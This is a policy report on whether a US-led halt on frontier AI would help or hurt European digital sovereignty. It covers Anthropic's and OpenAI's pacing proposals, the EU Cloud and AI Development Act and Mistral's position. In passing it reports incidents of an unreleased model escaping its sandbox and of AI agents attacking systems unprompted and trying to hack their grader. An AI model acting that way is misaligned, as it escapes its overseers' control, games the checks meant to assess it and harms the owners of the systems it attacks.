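# European digital sovereignty and a US-led halt on frontier AI

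## What a US-led halt on frontier AI would be

A halt on frontier AI is a binding stop on training or research that would raise AI capability above an agreed level. People could keep using existing systems that the rules permit. "Frontier" refers to models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. As of December 2026, the strongest come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so most proposals to slow or stop the work have the United States lead, alone or with China.

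The European Union is backing European models and data centres so that it depends less on American technology firms. A US-led halt on frontier AI might preserve the American lead, or it might give European developers time to catch up. Which is more likely depends on what the halt would forbid, at what level, and who would enforce it against whom.

No government has imposed a halt. Anthropic and OpenAI have not asked for one, but they have proposed weaker measures, mostly in the autumn of 2026.

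### How companies build a frontier model

Today's frontier models are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, which developers set in two stages.

In pretraining, they run trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model, which has to predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the right tokens become slightly more probable. The score is the loss, the average surprise per token:

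loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. At a perplexity of 8, the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

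In the other stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. This turns a pretrained model, which mostly continues text, into one that can write working code or act as an assistant.

Both stages use computation, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One of the best AI chips of 2023, running at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 475 years to do this, and ten thousand of them would take about two and a half weeks.

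A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips, the electricity to run them, and investors willing to fund the model before it earns anything. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new private funding in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Few companies can raise such sums, and most of them are American. American companies also have the largest data centres and ready access to chips from Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market. US export controls restrict which chips Chinese developers can buy, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones. Many of these Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

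Research matters as well as money and chips, because better training methods get more capability out of the same computation. AI systems now do a growing part of that research, which helps whoever already has the best system. Even so, the leading American companies remain close together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes them as "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

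The balance in training has shifted from pretraining toward reinforcement learning, which complicates any attempt to set a limit. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers in the United States, the EU, Britain and China were assuming that more capable AI would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, likewise describes little progress in scaling up pretraining and a turn to reinforcement learning. Pretraining still appears to be yielding gains, since the pretraining loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 both slope downward over time. But a rule that counts only pretraining misses a good part of what makes a current model capable.

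### Pacing, caps and a halt

News coverage tends to use "pause" or "slowdown" for policies that would have quite different effects.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. Anthropic has adopted a small pacing measure on its own. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into making later models more capable. Work continues during the wait, but the delay slightly slows the feedback loop in which models help improve their successors.

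A compute cap limits the total FLOP used to train a model, while a capability cap limits how able the model may be, as measured by tests or some other yardstick, regardless of the compute used. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a version of a capability cap in November 2026. The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the core of his proposal. Pachocki expects new and unforeseen abilities to appear once log-perplexity, which is the loss in the formula above, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor what models do.

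A halt goes further. The most developed example, which predates the company proposals, is a draft international agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, prohibit research towards such superintelligence, and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. Current applications would remain available, and the restrictions would last until development could go ahead without the dangers.

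Whether a cap amounts to a halt depends on its level and on how much development escapes it. If the cap is set above the capability of today's best model, it stops no one until someone reaches it, and it stops the leader first. A cap at the level of today's best model halts the leader, provided the measure it uses captures every way of increasing capability.

A US-led halt also differs from a pause by a single company. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a system. OpenAI could resume whenever it chose, and nothing in the pause required its competitors to stop.

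### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader scoring them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

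The essay also addresses the objection that people have called for pauses since 2023 and the predicted disasters did not arrive. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Researchers now have models that can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. Amodei argues that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

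The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
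- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, so far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three quantities that evaluators could measure: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own figures and said it would expect them to change if companies coordinated on the pace of development.

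Amodei says explicitly in the essay that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. He also promises that coordinated pacing would gain time without developers losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead in AI. That promise reassures an American reader but may well worry a European who wants to rely less on American developers.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. The essay moves from what companies might agree among themselves to what legislators should require of them. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. His argument depends heavily on the third reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in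 *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Anyone who doubts that safe development is possible has a reason to want a halt, and the essay does not address that reason.

The proposed legislation is based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a newsletter on the technology industry, companies would have to assess every frontier model when its training or internal use begins, well before any sale. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and the government could block internal training runs as well as releases. In September, Amodei had suggested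 two ways to pace the frontier, a limit on computing power for capabilities research and a bar on models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He now prefers the thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer.

Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train, which seems right. No other company proposal comes as close to a halt. An agency that refused every application above some level would be imposing a halt, though the essay describes case-by-case decisions through a defined administrative process. Amodei also intends the principles for state laws and for laws outside the United States.

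Anthropic has already adopted the 14-day wait. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (its parameters) against theft and to improve its alignment, the match between what the model does and what its developers intend. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary. Six weeks is a significant delay when rivals are a few months apart. But Anthropic chose, measured and announced the delay itself, while in the essay Amodei asks Congress to bind competitors that have made no such choice. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for these proposals outside Anthropic.

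OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. They adopt Pachocki's perplexity measure and would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

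Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a company broke the rules. OpenAI argues that without common rules, careful companies fall behind. As evidence, it cites its own pause in training and testing its most capable models in September, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

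Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. He accepted the goal but questioned the use of loss as the measure. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model capable, and it is easy to game. A limit on loss would also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

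Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* allows a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Ivanov used an index that combines many capability tests to score open-weight models that reason step by step before answering. Among models whose pretrained base had the same perplexity, scores still rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov calls far from given, a perplexity cap would at best halve the speed of progress, making it a form of pacing rather than a halt.

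Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total surprise of 1,000 units, but one divides the page into 500 tokens and the other into 800. Their losses per token are 2 and 1.25. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but the companies would first have to agree on which text to use.

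### Who would do the leading

"US-led" can mean that American companies lead the halt, that the US government leads it, or that the US and Chinese governments act jointly, and each version faces a different obstacle.

For the companies, the obstacle is antitrust law, because an agreement among competitors to slow down their products looks, legally, a lot like a cartel. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman answered that OpenAI would not wait for one. Within about a week of the September essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using the companies' public statements to allege an agreement to slow AI.

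Critics distrust the arrangement even if it turns out to be lawful. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race whose speed it proposes to regulate. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. These criticisms give outsiders, including European companies, grounds to ask for a say in the terms of a slowdown, though they don't show that a slowdown is unnecessary.

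The US government could remove the antitrust problem or impose limits itself, but so far it has declined to do either. AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration replied that the companies were trying to dig a moat, meaning a barrier that keeps competitors out.

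The administration's own policy is self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It lists four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. A vague reference to future laws or regulations leaves room for something stricter, but nothing in the accord slows or limits training.

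David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed the accord in a post on X and credited Trump with getting the companies to take responsibility for safety. Basu takes this to mean that Sacks considers the job done. Amodei, one of the signatories, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

Congress may take a different approach. Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. As Parekh notes, a bill would still need Trump's signature, and Trump has vowed not to "stifle" the technology.

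MIRI's draft agreement calls for joint leadership by Washington and Beijing, the option with the least support. In Part 2, Amodei asks the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety while maintaining export controls meant to keep China short of chips. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline through which the two countries would report AI incidents to each other, but it would not limit what either country may train.

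## What Europeans mean by digital sovereignty in AI

Digital sovereignty is Europe's ability to decide who runs the digital systems it relies on, how they work and which rules they follow. European politicians, officials and companies mostly accept roughly this definition, but they use the term for quite different aims. A halt on frontier AI could set back some of these aims without affecting others.

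Official definitions of digital sovereignty are too broad to settle what Europeans mean by it. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, defines EU digital sovereignty as the capacity for "strategic independence in the digital domain" while Europe remains open and connected to the rest of the world. According to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), the centre divides this into four dimensions: people's rights and skills, competitive markets, secure infrastructure and software, and legitimate governance. Almost any digital policy would fit under one of them. Gaia-X, an earlier EU-backed attempt to link European cloud providers into one network, had the same problem. Its chief executive later admitted that there was "never a common definition of what digital sovereignty means", according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development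 Act*.

### Five meanings

In arguments about AI, people use the phrase for at least five things:

- European ownership: Europeans own the companies that develop the models and run the data centres. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes AI sovereignty in the traditional sense as a policy of placing models, infrastructure and data in the hands of domestic actors.
- Legal independence: no foreign government can order a service to hand over data or shut down. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data from American providers even when the servers are abroad, as Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) explains.
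- Ability to build: Europe has the people, data and computing power to train a capable model itself.
- Freedom to switch: a customer can leave a supplier without losing data or rebuilding its software. The EU's Data Act already gives cloud customers some protection here.
- A say over the rules: Europe decides the conditions for selling and using AI on its territory, and takes part when others negotiate international ones.

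Europe can have one of these without the others. It already has considerable influence over rules. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends promoting the code as a global safety baseline. But none of those companies is European, and their signatures don't give Europe the expertise to train its own models.

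Legal independence used to be mainly about surveillance. It became about access to models in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to switch off its Fable model for every foreign national, according to *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, an investor's essay published by Air Street Press. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* reports that a leading American model was suspended nine days after the Commission presented its sovereignty plans.

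Strategic autonomy is a broader idea, the ability to act alone in security and economic policy when partners object or will not help. Digital sovereignty contributes to strategic autonomy but does not guarantee it, since a government might run its ministries on European software and still need American satellites to fight a war.

Self-sufficiency means making everything at home, and no country does that in AI. Brookings traces Nvidia's supply chain to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips on lithography machines that contain German optics and are supplied only by the Dutch company ASML. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, cite an estimate that a fully sovereign European stack, meaning every layer from chips and data centres to models and applications, would take $300 billion and a decade of investment,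 which they regard as unaffordable. ASML's position suggests that Europe can have bargaining power without self-sufficiency if others also depend on it.

### How EU law is defining the term

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, as part of the Tech Sovereignty Package. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* lists the other parts as the Chips Act 2.0, an open source strategy and a roadmap for digitalisation and AI in energy. The package is a response to a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, who had called for less dependence on foreign technology.

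The Act cannot become law until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, both agree to it. European Parliament Research still listed it as a proposal on 18 November. According to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026), members of the European Parliament want the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European technology companies grow. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that Connect Europe, which represents large telecoms companies, supports the general direction of Parliament's draft report but objects to extending mandatory sovereignty requirements to private operators of critical services. Under its own, milder text, the Commission could require risk assessments and countermeasures from private companies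 in highly critical sectors.

Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* makes its complaint in the title. The list of definitions in the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) covers "frontier AI" and "AI agent" but not sovereignty. The working definition is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which set out four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy:

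- Level 1: the provider has its legal base in the EU and keeps its servers and customer data there, unless the public body asks for something else. The provider assesses itself.
- Level 2: an independent auditor checks the provider. A foreign-controlled company can pass if it shows that its parent cannot read customer data, interrupt the service or make it apply foreign sanctions.
- Level 3: foreign-controlled companies cannot qualify unless the Commission has approved their home country. The staff must be EU citizens.
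- Level 4: the exception for approved countries disappears, and no foreign company may effectively control how the software develops.

These criteria are mainly about ownership and legal independence. They address freedom to switch by requiring providers, from level 2, to have a plan for replacing foreign software if the vendor fails or a foreign state restricts it. The levels include no criterion for the ability to build.

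For level 3, the Commission could approve a country only if it met six conditions. The country could not, for example, have measures that force a provider to disrupt its service or that hold back state-of-the-art technology. After the order to Anthropic in June, it is hard to see how the United States could meet these conditions.

Only 1 percent of public-sector data, in areas such as defence and national security, would need level 4, the strictest level, according to the Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief* (2026). In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Warso and Irion write that about 70 percent of public-sector activities would stay at level 1. They expect the Act to preserve the status quo, because level 2 leaves room for the big American cloud companies and because the levels may become a ceiling on what public authorities can demand. Opponents,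 mostly from outside the EU, object instead that the proposal is discriminatory.

Separately, one of the Act's objectives is to advance the EU's capabilities in frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose models, and systems built on them, that "approach, reach or exceed the current state of the art". EU programmes could fund frontier projects as "strategic assets". The annexes describe a "grand challenge" to develop models with superior reasoning that can act as agents, and to pioneer new capabilities. If Parliament and the Council keep this wording, the EU will be legally committed to supporting the kind of research a halt might forbid.

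### Three hard cases

Mistral, the Paris company that develops Europe's best-known language models, uses Nvidia chips. Kilo's *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that ASML is a major shareholder in Mistral with a seat on its strategic committee. Mistral gives Europe some ability to build large models because its engineers know how to train them. An American order could not erase the models Mistral has already trained, but export restrictions could deprive it of chips for the next one. Customers can move a model to another host if Mistral publishes the weights, but Mistral would find it much harder to leave Nvidia.

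The Commission's criteria exclude hardware, so American chips would not count against a European cloud service. Warso and Irion object that hardware and software dependencies are closely connected. Nvidia's chips, for example, rely on Nvidia's own software, which the criteria do cover. An auditor who took level 4 literally might fail a service for using that software while ignoring the chips.

A European company that runs a closed American model under licence in its own data centre can protect data quite well, because the CLOUD Act applies to American providers and the European operator may be the only one holding the data. The arrangement does little for continuity of service. The US government can order the developer to withdraw the licence or stop updates, and the developer sets the price and decides which versions remain available. The operator could switch to another model, but its customers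 would lose the one they had built their products around. The operator's staff also learn to run a frontier model but not to train one.

Kilo instead recommends adapting Chinese open-weight models with permissive licences and hosting them in European data centres. Once the host has downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor the Chinese government can switch the model off, and users' data can stay in Europe. But Europeans had no part in the training, cannot easily check the model for hidden behaviour, and depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing new versions. Adapting such a model develops useful skills, but far fewer than pretraining one requires.

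| Meaning | Mistral model trained on Nvidia chips | American closed model in a European-owned data centre | Chinese open-weight model hosted by a European company |
|---|---|---|---|
| European ownership | Yes, apart from the chip supplier | Data centre only | Data centre only |
| Legal independence | Yes for existing models, no for future chips | Partly for data, no for continued access | Yes for the downloaded copy |
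| Ability to build | Yes, while chips are available | No | Only to adapt |
| Freedom to switch | Yes for customers if the weights are open, hardly for Mistral | Limited | Yes |
| A say over the rules | Yes, including over training in Europe | Over sale and use in Europe | Over sale and use in Europe |

None of the three has all five. Legal independence in these cases depends less on the developer's nationality than on who holds the weights. The Chinese and American models both run in European buildings, but the Chinese one does better because its European host has its own copy of the weights and the right to keep using it.

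### Does sovereignty require frontier models?

In the autumn of 2026, European leaders and technology executives argued openly about whether Europe should keep trying to build frontier models. In her State of the Union address in September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europeans can gain the most from frontier technology without developing it themselves, according to 观察者网's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by Politico. Max Junestrand, chief executive of the Swedish legal AI company Legora, thinks a competitive European frontier lab is very unrealistic. He wants public and private money to be spent on creating value with AI rather than on catching up.

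Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued against leaving frontier models to the United States and China in "Build or surrender", an essay he published on LinkedIn on 15 October. He called doing so "a fundamental mistake" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). He compared the choice to Europe's earlier one about the internet, after which Europeans came to pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. He also argued that the owner of a closed model controls its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. A few days later he warned that if Europe only built applications on foreign models, it would get the "leftovers" and a large trade deficit.

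Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, makes a similar economic argument. Some of the money that software companies used to spend on engineers' salaries now goes to AI models. If those models are American, money that once paid people in Europe goes to the United States.

The €260 billion shows what dependence on foreign cloud and software costs, but it does not show that Europe could avoid a similar bill for AI by trying to build its own models. Those models would have to be good enough for customers to choose them. The computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, interviewed in *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026), blames national silos for holding Europe back. He is one of 59 founders and scientists behind The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter that urges leaders to secure money for AI in the EU's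 budget for 2028 to 2034. The 35 models support the case for pooling effort, but a sceptic could equally cite them as evidence that Europe has been trying to build models with little success.

The positions of Mensch, Kutylowski and Junestrand match their commercial interests. Mensch and Kutylowski sell their own models, while Junestrand sells an application. Von der Leyen's position is less clear, because her Commission had proposed support for frontier AI three months before her speech.

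Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, has a stronger argument for concentrating on use. Computation keeps getting more efficient, and developers cannot stop competitors from distilling their models (training new models on the outputs of existing ones). Bruegel therefore expects competitors at the frontier to converge quickly and sees little point in a race that nobody can lead for long. Europe could instead specialise in fitting AI into industrial production, often with small models trained on a company's own data. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, likewise thinks Europe needs the most useful models rather than the most powerful ones.

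The small gap between the best open-weight models and the American leaders supports Bruegel's view of the technology. But this convergence helps Europe only while someone keeps publishing good models or selling access to them. Von der Leyen and Junestrand mainly talk about economic value, while Mensch also talks about who can change the terms or end the service. These are separate concerns, because a country can earn a great deal from a technology that another country can switch off.

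### A reserve capability and a shared stack

Ward-Jackson and McBride propose "AI latency", a position between the two camps. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has the reactors, separated plutonium and engineers to make them fairly quickly if it had to. Similarly, Europe would rely on foreign frontier models in normal times but keep the ability to produce a "good enough" replacement in a crisis.

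A coalition of willing countries would start with a permanent programme for distilling and adapting open-weight models, as Singapore does with its SEA-LION models. The members would share datasets and computing power, and train people in every stage of making a model. Their governments would practise moving public services from one model to another before they had to do it in an emergency. They would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of access in critical sectors. Without that agreement, the coalition would probably be paralysed when Europe needed a replacement.

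Ward-Jackson and McBride present this as an alternative to AI sovereignty, but it is sovereignty in two of its meanings, a modest ability to build and the freedom to switch. It also looks feasible. With enough chips, pretraining can take only weeks, so the training run need not cause the delay, but Europe would need the chips, the data and an experienced team beforehand. The nuclear comparison is weakest on upkeep. Plutonium remains usable for decades, while an AI team and its chips can fall behind within a few years, so Europe would have to keep paying for a reserve it hoped not to use.

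Brookings recommends sharing the work with other countries. Its "third AI technology stack" would be an alternative to the American and Chinese ones, with Europe leading a group that might include Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and Britain. Europe would control the layers where it has an advantage and rely on partners for the rest, which Brookings calls "strategic interdependence". The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had promoted a similar "third way" at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, with India as a main partner.

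The difficulties are funding and giving other countries a reason to join. Supporters of EuroStack, a plan for a European-led stack, want to invest €300 billion over ten years. Brookings points out that five American companies planned to spend up to $320 billion on AI in 2025 alone. It also admits that EuroStack's supporters have not explained why other countries should side with Europe instead of the United States or China, whose AI is already proven. Brookings would ideally include the United States in the group, which would add the missing technology but also keep some of the dependence that Europeans want to escape. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among Brookings's donors, though it states that they do not influence its findings.

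### What a halt could threaten

The ability to build is the most exposed to a halt. If a halt bound European developers, they could not train models above the agreed level. The EU would then have to give up part of the frontier AI objective in the Cloud and AI Development Act, because developers could not "exceed" a frozen state of the art, though they could still "approach" or "reach" it. A reserve capability like the one Ward-Jackson and McBride propose needs only a model that is good enough, so it would survive unless the limit were well below today's best models.

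A halt could also leave Europe without a say in the rules. If the United States set the limit, alone or with China, and decided when to lift it, Europe would have to accept terms it had no part in writing. This would be a loss of sovereignty even if most Europeans thought the limit wise. A European seat in the negotiations would reduce the problem, even if the limit stayed the same.

The effect of a halt on Europe's legal independence depends on who enforces it. European governments could ratify an agreement and enforce it through their own courts and regulators. If the United States instead enforced the halt by ordering its companies to withhold chips, cloud services or models, Europe would face the kind of foreign control that the Commission wants to keep out of the most sensitive public services.

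A halt would leave European ownership largely untouched, since it does not require anyone to sell a company or a data centre. Europeans would also keep most of their freedom to switch, because permitted systems would stay in use and models they had already downloaded would keep running. Customers would have less choice if the terms also stopped developers from publishing new open-weight models below the limit.

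## Mistral, the AI gigafactories and the gap with American labs

Europe's ability to train its own large language models depends mainly on one company, Mistral, and on the AI gigafactories, very large data centres that the EU wants private consortia to build. A halt could stop Mistral's next models and reduce demand for the gigafactories. Europe's loss would depend on how much progress Mistral and the gigafactories have made and how far ahead the American companies are.

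### Mistral's money and its newest model

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes this as the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Mistral will spend part of the money on computing capacity for training.

Samsung Electronics led the round, with PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, an EU-backed growth fund managed by the investment firm EQT, as co-leads. Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock also bought stakes. Nvidia invested again alongside ASML and several American venture capital firms. Mistral therefore has a good deal of foreign capital, which matters much more to people who define sovereignty as European ownership than to those who define it as the ability to build.

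Mistral opened a preview of its flagship model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October and released the weights on 29 October. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only about 49 billion for each token, because a routing step sends the token through only a few of its 128 blocks, called experts. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*, reports that Mistral trained it from scratch in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for this generation, training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Franzen that larger models would follow.

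Independent testers rate Large 4 as a big step for Mistral but a middling model by world standards. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, combines nine tests of office work, programming and science into its Intelligence Index. In the firm's *Mistral* ranking, Large 4 scores 26 and Medium 3.5, released in April, scores 5. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) places Large 4 tenth of 23 models on that index. It is the best open-weight model from the West but trails the leading Chinese ones.

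Large 4 does better in coding. Mistral reports that it scored 48 percent on a coding index that Artificial Analysis runs, level with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, while using 47 percent fewer tokens per task. In blind comparisons of code, human graders preferred Large 4 to three Chinese models, but on 78 percent of prompts they preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4, and Opus 5.5 is not Anthropic's strongest model.

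Some of Mistral's other comparisons are weaker than they look. Its chart puts Large 4 ahead of its open-weight rivals on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, but Franzen notes that scores on this test depend heavily on the software in which each model runs. Mistral also reports 82 percent, the highest of any model, on a test in which a model must reproduce a real security flaw and then patch it. Maier points out that several leading closed models score near zero on this test because they refuse the task. The test therefore partly measures what each company permits its models to do.

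The licence on the weights lets anyone download, modify and use the model, but a company needs a separate agreement with Mistral to sell access to it as a service.

### The gap in capability

The best single yardstick for comparing developers is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds it by fitting one curve to the results of many models on many benchmarks:

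expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Because Epoch estimates all the values together, it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

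In mid-September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held the top ten places in Epoch AI's *Models* ranking, and the leader scored 166. Epoch's November newsletter put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied it. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It has risen faster recently, by about 11 points in the five months between Claude Fable 5 in June and its successor in November.

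This table uses Epoch's scores for individual models to show how Mistral has fared. The lag is the time between the release of the first model to reach about the same score and the release of Mistral's model.

| Mistral model | Released | Index | Best model at the time | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 2.5 | About 4 months |
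| Large 2 (update) | November 2024 | 128.8 | o1-mini, 136.6 | 7.9 | 6 months |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | o3, 147.1 | 11.7 | 8 months |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 19.2 | 16 months |

The lag roughly quadrupled in under two years, partly because OpenAI moved early to models that reason at length before answering and Mistral followed later. The table also puts Mistral at a slight disadvantage, because the Medium models were not its largest. The estimates are uncertain too. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Medium 3.5 runs from 139.7 to 145.3, and at the top of that range the lag would be about a year.

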